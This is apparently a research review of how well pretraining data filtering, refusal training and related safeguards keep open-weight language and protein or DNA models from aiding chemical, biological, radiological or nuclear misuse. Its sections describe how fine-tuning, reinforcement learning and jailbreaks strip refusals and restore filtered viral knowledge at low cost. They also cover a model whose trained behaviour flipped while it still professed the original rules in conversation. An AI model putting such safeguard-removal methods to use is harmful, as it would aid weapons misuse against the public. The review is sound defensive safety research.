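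In an experiment on models with up to 110 billion parameters, a small amount of contrary training largely undid behaviour taught earlier. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, taught a model to assign ships to trade routes according to a charter of fair rules rather than by price. They trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest option reduced this to 13%. In conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it would not have noticed the change.

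These studies suggest that behaviour learned during pretraining can survive modest later training that doesn't contradict it, may fade under long reinforcement learning, and is quickly lost when later examples contradict it. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for misuse can make every example contradict its safety training. Safety text in pretraining is therefore more useful against accidental loss of safe behaviour, such as when a hospital adapts a model to its own records, than against a deliberate attack.

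### What follows for CBRN misuse

Neither *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* nor *Beyond Safe Data* reports separate results for CBRN requests. Both use general collections of harmful requests, and Sam and colleagues write that their approach would probably need more work for bioweapons. The results show more durable refusal but do not measure whether the models lack dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues' token inoculation is the closest test on hazardous biology, but they did not design it for open weights.

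One experiment in *Beyond Safe Data* bears on how a CBRN filter should work. Li and colleagues invented a small world of drugs and their effects, and trained models with 135 million parameters on text about it. They classed statements that a drug causes a dangerous effect as harmless, because a patient might need to know, and statements naming a drug that would cause a given dangerous effect as harmful. The filter removed only the harmful statements, but the model could often infer them by reversing the harmless ones. It gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time with a forced opening and 43.2% of the time after benign fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings instead of removing them led to higher rates, 43% and 62%.

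Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73% to 54%. Part of that fall was unavoidable, since some permitted questions were about the effects the filter had removed. Adding reflections to the narrowly filtered text kept accuracy at 75% and cut harmful answers to 7.6% and 2.2%. But the reflections only stopped the model from giving the answer, and it could still make the dangerous inference. For open-weight models, this favours filtering out the facts behind a weapon as well as the instructions, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do with their broad filter.

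Reflections could still complement such a filter, because a model can judge a passage that a user pastes into the prompt as well as text that it writes itself. To test this, researchers could continue training the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released, each with and without reflections. The late-stage results suggest that they wouldn't have to repeat all of pretraining. All four versions would then get the same post-training, including reflections, and be tested with hazardous and harmless biology papers in the prompt. The researchers would repeat the test after benign and adversarial fine-tuning, with the attacker in full control of the data and software, and measure both whether the models answer and whether their answers are correct.

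Reflections need unsafe examples, but the filter has removed the biological ones. The researchers could use unsafe text about other subjects and test whether the habit extends to virology. They could also include hazardous passages in the training data but train the model to predict only the verdict that follows, as in Rathi and Radford's loss masking. That might teach the model to recognise the subject, but they would have to check that it did not also teach some of the facts.

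## Do the findings hold for frontier models, other weapon types and biological design models?

The most detailed experiments on filtering used language models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and most of these experiments tested biology or a harmless stand-in for it. There is less evidence on commercial models, which are far larger, on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on biological models that work with DNA or protein sequences instead of words. Much of that evidence is less favourable to filtering.

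### Anthropic's filter for all four weapon types

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested a filter that targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every pretraining document with a classifier and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one model in each pair on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents, because the team drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool.

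They first compared six kinds of classifier. The cheapest matched documents against a list of names connected with CBRN weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about harmful content, was among the most expensive. Another was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The team had no labelled documents for the comparison, so they had Claude write harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions. Prompted Claude scored 0.96 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

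Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier for that. They also tried adding Claude or the list of names as an extra check. With Claude added, the trained models scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than models trained without filtering, and adding the list brought no consistent benefit. They chose the small classifier alone. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which Claude had done best. A developer therefore cannot rely on a classifier's accuracy on artificial documents, and may have to pretrain a model to find out whether the filter works.

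With the chosen filter, a model of "medium" size scored 30.8% on WMDP, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Random guessing would score 25%, so the share of above-chance accuracy that survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report is 2.9 percentage points in absolute terms. They found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge, or on exam questions about ordinary chemistry and biology. An overly aggressive filter did the most damage on those chemistry and biology questions. The mathematics results varied erratically from one threshold to another.

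The 33% may be somewhat overstated because the team chose that threshold from several for its balance of safety and usefulness. The reported error of ±0.4 points on each score also can't include the variation that comes from which questions WMDP contains. If the team used WMDP's 1,681 biology and chemistry questions, that variation alone would give each score a standard error of about 1.2 points. The difference between the two models is more reliable than either score because both answered the same questions.

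O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored close to chance only on questions without visible answer options. On the multiple-choice version, their two main filters removed 42% and 50% of the above-chance accuracy, so this result is closer to theirs than it looks from the near-chance scores.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could undo the effect of their filter, and left that to future work. Their experiment supports filtering as a way to limit what a model learns, but it doesn't show how long the effect would last in an open-weight model.

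### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Jerry Wei, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, later explained in a post on X why the company had not chosen filtering to protect against chemical and biological misuse. Wei acknowledged that filtering's main advantage is that jailbreaks and stolen weights matter less if the model knows little about the dangerous subject. But removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved the broader filters, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

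Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do research instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, but this did not give it enough assurance. It preferred the classifiers described in its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which sit outside the model. Wei argued that these adapt better to different threats and are easier to update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

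Wei's account doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiment, because a fall of 2.9 points on a multiple-choice test can be a 33% reduction or a small effect, depending on the measure. But Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effects were or how much harmless science the broader filters removed.

A co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, writing in a personal capacity on the forum LessWrong in 2026, asked for those missing details, including whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned terms or a filter with several stages, whether its tests were exam questions or realistic tasks, and whether it had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The co-author also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, adding more general biology in their place had prevented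 most of the damage to harmless knowledge, so some of the harm to science that Wei predicted might be avoidable.

The co-author also suggested a way to serve scientists who need the removed knowledge. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data for most people to use, then train a copy further on the removed text for registered researchers. A developer who publishes weights could do this too, by releasing only the filtered model.

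Another participant in the discussion took Wei's point about tools further, arguing that a company needs a safeguard other than filtering to stop a model from using dangerous documents it finds online. If that safeguard works, it should also stop the model from giving dangerous answers from memory, so filtering would overlap with it completely and add nothing. This is a good argument when the model is closed and its classifiers are nearly perfect, but if they are imperfect, filtering could still limit the harm from a jailbreak.

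The argument fails once the weights are public, because users can run the model without the classifiers. The co-author similarly said that companies can debate the drawbacks of filtering closed models only because they have other safeguards. Wei's doubts about filtering still apply to open-weight models, particularly since filtered models can use hazardous text that a user supplies, but open-weight developers can't adopt Anthropic's alternative.

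### Does filtering work better or worse at frontier scale?

The evidence on model size conflicts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering out medicine held larger models back more than smaller ones, but its largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology-related text in the pretraining data for gpt-oss, a much larger model, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model's performance on biology was "not off trend" compared with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and did not have the same reduction. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, O'Brien called Anthropic's results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance* and found both hard to reconcile with OpenAI's.

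The results may conflict because of differences in the filters as much as differences in model size. The medical filter removed most of the target text, whereas OpenAI only reduced the amount of biology text, which may still have left enough for a large model to learn from. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also weak because the two models may differ in ways unrelated to the filter.

Large models may also be better at working out what a filter has removed. A commenter on O'Brien's posts argued that a capable model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from general science and from traces in news and fiction. Very small models did something similar in the experiment with invented drugs. Reconstructing a working laboratory method would be far harder, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test models strong enough to attempt it. If large models can reconstruct such methods, a developer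 would need a broader filter, which would increase the harm to science that worried Wei.

Researchers could settle much of this by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at several sizes, up to tens of billions of parameters, using the same filter throughout. A *Deep Ignorance* co-author wrote that the research groups EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering's effects change with scale but lacked the computing power.

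### Chemical, radiological and nuclear knowledge

Chen and colleagues filtered text about all four weapon types, but of these WMDP covers only biological and chemical weapons, so its score does not directly reflect how much radiological or nuclear text the filter removed.

| Weapon type | Text that researchers filtered | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Biology close to weapons work (O'Brien and colleagues); CBRN text (Chen and colleagues) | Separate biology scores, before and after fine-tuning; part of a pooled score |
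| Chemical | CBRN text (Chen and colleagues) | Part of a pooled score |
| Radiological | CBRN text (Chen and colleagues) | No questions in WMDP |
| Nuclear | CBRN text (Chen and colleagues); nuclear physics (Roland and colleagues) | No questions in WMDP; prediction of text on restricted subjects, before and after fine-tuning |

The pooled score is weak evidence about chemistry because about three-quarters of WMDP's biology and chemistry questions concern biology. A fall of 3.8 points in biology, with no change in chemistry, would be enough to produce the 2.9-point fall that Chen and colleagues found. A separate chemistry score would help, but WMDP has only 408 chemistry questions, so the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of about six points either way, if the errors are independent. An effect the size of Anthropic's could easily go unnoticed.

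For nuclear weapons, the closest evidence comes from experiments by Roland and colleagues that included nuclear physics among the restricted subjects. But nuclear physics is an ordinary university subject, and a model's ability to predict the text of papers about it is only loosely related to whether it could help with a weapon.

Results from biology may not transfer to other weapon types. The chemistry behind chemical weapons probably shares more vocabulary with industry, farming and medicine than the biology behind biological weapons does, so a keyword filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues used would either miss more hazardous text or remove more harmless text.

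Filtered knowledge may also be easier to reconstruct in chemistry and physics than in biology. Many facts about an organism come from experiments and could not have been deduced from general principles. A model that has learned physics can calculate some of what a filter removed, and strong models are good at calculation.

Governments keep much of what they know about nuclear weapons design secret, so an attacker would struggle to find good text for retraining a filtered model. But the secret documents would not have been in the pretraining corpus either, so the filter would have removed less of value. Obtaining radioactive material is also a major obstacle to building a nuclear or radiological weapon, and filtering does not affect it. The same loss of knowledge could therefore reduce risk more for some weapons than for others.

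### Missing viruses in Evo 2 and ESM3

Biological foundation models learn to predict sequences of DNA letters or amino acids, much as language models learn to predict words. Scientists use them to estimate the effects of mutations and to design new sequences, and an attacker might use the same abilities to modify a pathogen.

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced Evo 2, one of the best-known biological design models, which was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. "We just wanted to be extra careful," the computational biologist Brian Hie told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2026).

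ESM3-open, a model that designs proteins, had a similar filter. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that handles descriptions of what proteins do. Having a second safeguard in addition to filtered training data is unusual for a biological model.

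The exclusions weakened both models on viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that Evo 2 became worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and making predictions about them. ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only slightly worse on other proteins.

Two teams then tried to restore Evo 2's missing abilities by fine-tuning its 7-billion-parameter version. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Boyi Wei, Zora Che and colleagues trained it on some viruses and tested it on related ones they had held back. After less than one hour of training on a data-centre processor, it predicted closely related viruses as well as it predicted harmless sequences of a kind found in its original training data. Predicting more distant relatives was much harder. The model improved only partly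 in one case and, after far more training, showed no significant improvement in another.

The team also compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, which is 0 when the two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Fine-tuning for 29 processor-hours raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a protein model trained without a filter. The team reached almost the same figure without fine-tuning by fitting a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activations. They interpret this as evidence that the model had acquired relevant knowledge despite the filter. However, the same method gave about 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary language model, so much of the result may come from the examples used to fit the formula. The researchers stress that the correlations remain modest and that attackers could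 not readily exploit them.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the model on a much smaller set of 110 viral genomes. This slightly improved its predictions of 12 other viral genomes, but not significantly more than fine-tuning on viruses that infect only bacteria. They also tested whether the model could recognise mutations with a particular effect in a virus it had never seen. It scored 0.59 (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1). A specialised tool scored 0.8, so on this task the recovered ability added little to existing software.

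Neither team had a version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data for comparison, so they could show that some of the lost ability returned, but not what share.

### Filtering protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Aaron Maiwald and colleagues at UK AISI and several universities made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) by training protein models with and without viral data. They used the design of ESM-2, an established family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens (a token is essentially one amino acid). The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

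Filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size because unfiltered models improved much more than filtered ones. Between the smallest and largest models, the rank correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved equally.

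The broadest filter also weakened the models most on viral proteins, again with little effect on other proteins. This differs from Wei's account of broad filters in language models, perhaps because viral proteins are easier to separate from the rest of biology than text about weapons is. The filter still has a drawback, since vaccine researchers need models that understand viruses.

The losses behind this average varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, one viral family accounted for about three-quarters of the loss in predicting hidden amino acids, and some families showed almost no loss in predicting mutation effects. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

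Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, took 12 to 20 processor-hours, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Recovering the ability to predict mutation effects cost less than a third of that $79. Pretraining the same model would cost roughly $19,000 at the same prices, so the attacker needed less than 0.5 per cent of the original computation. These figures exclude the work of finding the sequences, but most of the sequences are already public.

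The attack on the protein models was longer relative to pretraining than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which may explain why filtering looks much less effective here. Scaled to the largest protein model's pretraining, the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would have used about 170 million tokens, whereas full recovery took roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion. The protein models might also have looked resistant if the researchers had stopped that early, and the filtered language models might have caught up with unfiltered ones if the attack on them had continued.

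The cost of recovery rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the increase so far is modest. If the number of tokens stayed about the same and the cost grew in proportion to parameter count, restoring a 40-billion-parameter model, the size of the largest Evo 2, would cost about $1,000. This estimate is rough because Evo 2 has a different design and learns from DNA.

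Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored part of the lost ability. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting mutation effects on viral proteins, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. An unfiltered model given the same training still performed better, so the filter retained some effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, unrelated text did not help the filtered models recover. Proteins follow common physical rules, which may make training on one group more useful for predictions about another.

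### Why there is seldom a refusal layer to add

Few biological models have any other safeguard to combine with filtering. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 1.4% of biological models that are not language models, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

One reason is that refusal training depends on requests made in words. Someone who asks a chat model for help often reveals what the help is for, and the model can decline in writing. A protein model receives part of a sequence and predicts the amino acids that complete it. It can't refuse in words, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker could enter the same sequence.

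A chat model that operates a biological model for a user could refuse harmful requests. But if the biological model has open weights, an attacker can run it directly, bypassing both the chat model and any program that screens sequences before or after the biological model processes them.

Suppression after pretraining is a more promising addition, because methods such as RMU and circuit breaking act on activations and don't need language. In principle, a developer could remove viral sequences from a protein model's training data and also train the model to mishandle them. This might matter most for protein models that look up related sequences when they run. Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may be less effective in such models, since the models could use viral proteins absent from their training data, much as filtered language models can use a paper in the prompt. But fine-tuning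 soon undoes this kind of suppression in language models, and there is little reason to expect it to last longer in protein models.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to train them for dangerous uses. Their results with narrower filters give some support for controlling data, because a model trained without certain viral families did not learn to model them well from others. Such controls would come too late for sequences already public, but they could still cover data that laboratories have yet to produce.

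## What have developers of released open-weight models combined and reported?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is the best-documented large open-weight model that combines a CBRN filter with refusal training. It has 117 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but uses only about 5 billion of them per token. OpenAI attacked the model before releasing it and reported the results.

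### What OpenAI built into gpt-oss

OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. OpenAI does not report what share of the corpus the filters removed or how much hazardous text they missed, so outsiders cannot compare them with the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

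In post-training, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. On a test of known jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers to about 98% of prompts about violence and non-violent crime, roughly the same share as the closed model o4-mini.

Wallace and colleagues easily removed the model's refusals with an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning of the training settings it kept its general abilities.

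### How the modified model compared with others

After removing the refusals, OpenAI continued the malicious fine-tuning with biology data and a web browser, then ran four main biology tests:

- Long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, which another model graded against detailed rubrics.
- Multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge.
- 108 short-answer questions about errors inserted into published laboratory protocols.
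- Troubleshooting questions about 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that nobody can find online.

Most of these tests are harmless stand-ins for weapons work, and the released model refused often only on the long-form questions. SecureBio ran four further tests. The table shows how gpt-oss did after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI used a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse, and used jailbreaks to get around the other models' refusals.

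| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Lower | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 |
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Average of SecureBio's four tests | About level | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 |

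The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified gpt-oss had not reached that level either. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models, because another open model already performed nearly as well on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

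The argument from existing models is the weaker of the two. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they were released partway through the process. OpenAI says these newer models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not move the frontier significantly. By this standard, each developer's release makes the next one easier to justify. Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering absolute risk, because a series of small steps could bring open models to a high level of risk without any one release standing out.

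The argument from o3 depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold for "High" capability, which outsiders cannot check. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the method at OpenAI's request, made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI fully carried out five of those six. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

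The missing criteria matter most for the test on errors in published protocols, which METR notes was the only one of four biology tests where o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. The conclusion that o3 and gpt-oss are both below "High" may therefore depend heavily on one skill. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

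### Why the result cannot be divided between the safeguards

The study estimates the risk of gpt-oss as a whole, but separating the effects of data filtering and refusal training would require comparing models with both safeguards, each one alone, and neither. The released gpt-oss had both, and the version trained to stop refusing is a fair approximation of a model with filtering alone. OpenAI did not report results for a gpt-oss pretrained on unfiltered data, with or without refusal training.

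The closest substitute is a comparison with o4-mini, which did about as well on biology as gpt-oss even though OpenAI halved the biology data only for gpt-oss. However, this comparison tests the halving rather than the CBRN filter. If OpenAI used the same filter for o4-mini, the comparison would not show the filter's effect.

The attack was also better suited to defeating refusal training than data filtering. Reinforcement learning is good at removing refusals and sharpening skills that a model already has. The natural way to attack a filter is to train the model on the documents it removed. Wallace and colleagues did not do this, but they list it among the ways an attacker might get more out of the model. They suggest that more pretraining on biology might not bring quick gains, because halving the biology data had made so little difference. That is plausible for general biology, but the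 result does not show that the same is true of the small set of hazardous documents.

Web browsing makes the filter's effect even harder to see. It lets a model look up missing facts, which makes a test close to open-book, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also did well on open-book tests. The modified gpt-oss could therefore have scored as it did whether the filter removed a lot of hazardous knowledge or almost none. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from malicious fine-tuning to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals.

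OpenAI's case for release rested on the model falling short of the "High" capability threshold even after an attack, so it did not require either safeguard to be durable. That argument will fail once open-weight models cross the threshold. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually do so, and write that safe releases will then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model towards certain tasks.

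### What other developers disclose

Developers used to report less about misuse of modified models. Wallace and colleagues cite the 2024 papers on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of developers estimating harm from how often a model refused unsafe prompts.

Accounts of more recent models vary widely. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American developer Thinking Machines describes its tests of its Inkling models. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Tse and colleagues describe the release of its successor, GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo have since taken the lead among Chinese and American open-weight models, respectively.

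| Model | What the developer reported or did | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | CBRN filter and refusal training; biology tests after removing refusals and adding specialist training | SecureBio tested biology; METR and others reviewed the method |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, 2026) | CBRN tests before and after removing refusals; calls filtering an open research question | FAR.AI tested CBRN capabilities before release |
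| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI, 2026) | No results from safeguard benchmarks | CAISI tested responses to sensitive biology questions after release |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI, 2026) | Staged release because of dual-use risks | Vetted security partners tested it before wider access |

Thinking Machines followed OpenAI in attacking its own models before release. It fine-tuned variants of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for dangerous capabilities. The variants gave no new help with CBRN tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that developers cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release.

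As the company describes it, this attack was milder than OpenAI's. Training a model to comply reveals knowledge that refusals had hidden, but it does not show how much a determined attacker could add with specialist data. The post gives no scores, so readers cannot check its comparison with other models. Like OpenAI, the company relied mainly on the limited capability of its models, and it expects to need a different approach as they approach the frontier.

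Thinking Machines is more hopeful about filtering training data than Anthropic was after trying it. It argues that models learn much dangerous biology as specific findings from particular documents, so a developer might withhold those documents without harming general intelligence. But it also warns that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. Thinking Machines' post does not describe a CBRN filter for its own model, Inkling.

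The public evidence on GLM-5.2's biological safeguards comes from CAISI, part of the US government. CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biology questions and measured how often it complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 complied much more often than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks did not make it much worse, and often made its answers less detailed.

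The comparison with American models is a poor measure of the safeguards inside the weights. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers outside the model, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Some of the gap may therefore come from those classifiers. Classifiers of this kind accounted for the difference in SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, and notes that users can remove it.

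Broader tests of refusals support the same conclusion. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the dangerous biology questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate. These results help predict how a model will respond to an ordinary user, but not how much retraining its safeguards would withstand.

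Governments have also tested some leading models only for risks other than CBRN misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release with open weights in July 2026. The two institutes concentrated on cyber capabilities, so their assessment does not help to judge CBRN safeguards.

A former American diplomat, writing in Just Security, overstates the difference between American and Chinese developers by claiming that American developers test rigorously and document extensively while Chinese developers do neither. The missing safeguard results for GLM-5.2 support the complaint, but Z.AI gave vetted partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, and Tse and colleagues cite the peer-reviewed paper on DeepSeek-R1 as an example of good documentation. The diplomat also reports that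 CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results then stalled inside the government, so developers are not responsible for all the missing information about Chinese models.

Incomplete disclosure makes it hard to learn from any of these releases. Casper and colleagues observe that model cards often leave out how much data a developer filtered and how much computation the filtering took. When filtering seems to work in one model but not another, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was the filter, the size of the model or the test.

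### What the published guidance recommends

Casper et al. and Tse et al. both advise developers to combine safeguards, with data filtering as the first layer. Casper et al. describe tamper-resistant training and unlearning as additional defences, and also cover tampering tests, staged release and tools for tracing modified copies. They present all of these as open technical problems. For filtering, the open questions include whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters, and how to filter a corpus in many languages, which matters for models that train on both Chinese and English text.

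Tse and colleagues recommend layering safeguards because a model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous text that a user or a search tool supplies, and because researchers cannot yet say exactly which text gives a model which capability. They suggest adding tamper-resistant training and releasing the weights with guard models, which screen prompts and replies. Anyone who runs the model can switch the guard models off, but they may prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled users.

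Tse and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. The experiments support layering safeguards mainly as protection against ordinary users, since the other groups can remove circuit breaking or refusal training by fine-tuning and share the modified model.

Tse and colleagues would require developers to evaluate a model's worst-case behavior under adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also want developers to consider other changes users might make, such as editing the weights, removing parts of the network or merging the model with another. Testers would need full access to the weights. They say the developer should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the post-training or the tools the model can use.

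The framework also sets a lower bar for what counts as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release.

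Like the green-zone rule, OpenAI's case for gpt-oss concerned the model after an attack. The framework's example of a more cautious route is the staged release of GLM-5.3. Z.AI first let security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through its own service. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer a chance to find problems while it can still correct them, but it does not make the safeguards more durable after the last stage.

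Z.AI helped write the framework, and following it is voluntary. The zones depend on an overall judgement of the model's capability, the likely attackers, the setting and society's defences, and the framework sets no numerical limit for any of them. Two developers could therefore test similar models in the same way and reach different decisions.

The recommended tests also treat the model as a whole, so a developer could run them all and still not know whether its filter had helped. Pretraining a frontier model twice would be too expensive for most developers, but they could train two small models, one on unfiltered data and one on data passed through the same filter, as Anthropic did. They could then publish both models' scores after an attack, and the final model's scores before and after removing its refusals. This would not prove how the filter works at full size, but it would be more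 informative than a model card stating only that the developer used one.

### Could the same tools serve censorship?

A method that keeps a model from learning about weapons could also keep it from learning about a massacre or an opposition party. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. They consider filtering pretraining data harder to misuse than post-training because it requires control over pretraining and a lot of compute. But filtering also has the deepest effect, since a model cannot repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies the information later.

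The main evidence cited is a 2024 *Financial Times* article, which reported that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of politically sensitive keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly also requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. OpenAI also combined a filter with refusal training for gpt-oss, but targeted different content.

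One reply is that censors did not need CBRN research to get started. Chinese companies were already filtering political text before O'Brien and colleagues published their filter in 2025, and keyword lists and classifiers are much older. This only partly answers the objection, because researchers are still improving the methods. A document filter that removes every page mentioning a forbidden event also discards a lot of useful text, which is a drawback for censors. Token-level filtering could remove only the mentions.

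Open weights give users some protection against censorship, but durable safeguards weaken that protection. The search company Perplexity, for example, further trained DeepSeek R1 to remove censorship and published the result. If DeepSeek had filtered the censored history out of the pretraining data, Perplexity would also have had to teach the model that history. Users could still paste a historical account into the prompt, but only if they knew something was missing. Someone planning an attack knows what to look for, whereas a student may never ask about an event they haven't heard of. A filtered model's ability to use information supplied in the prompt may therefore help attackers more than it helps people living under censorship.

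A stronger reply is that outsiders can inspect a filter's purpose and scope if the developer allows it. Ball and Hackemann regard alignment research as necessary to prevent serious harm and do not want to halt it. They call for competition between different models, better auditing, public education, and researchers who pay more attention to how others might misuse their methods. A developer with a CBRN filter could publish how much text it removed from each subject and let independent reviewers examine the rules and a sample of the removed documents. Reviewers could then check that the filter had removed weapons-related science and not political text, and the developer would not have to publish the hazardous material.
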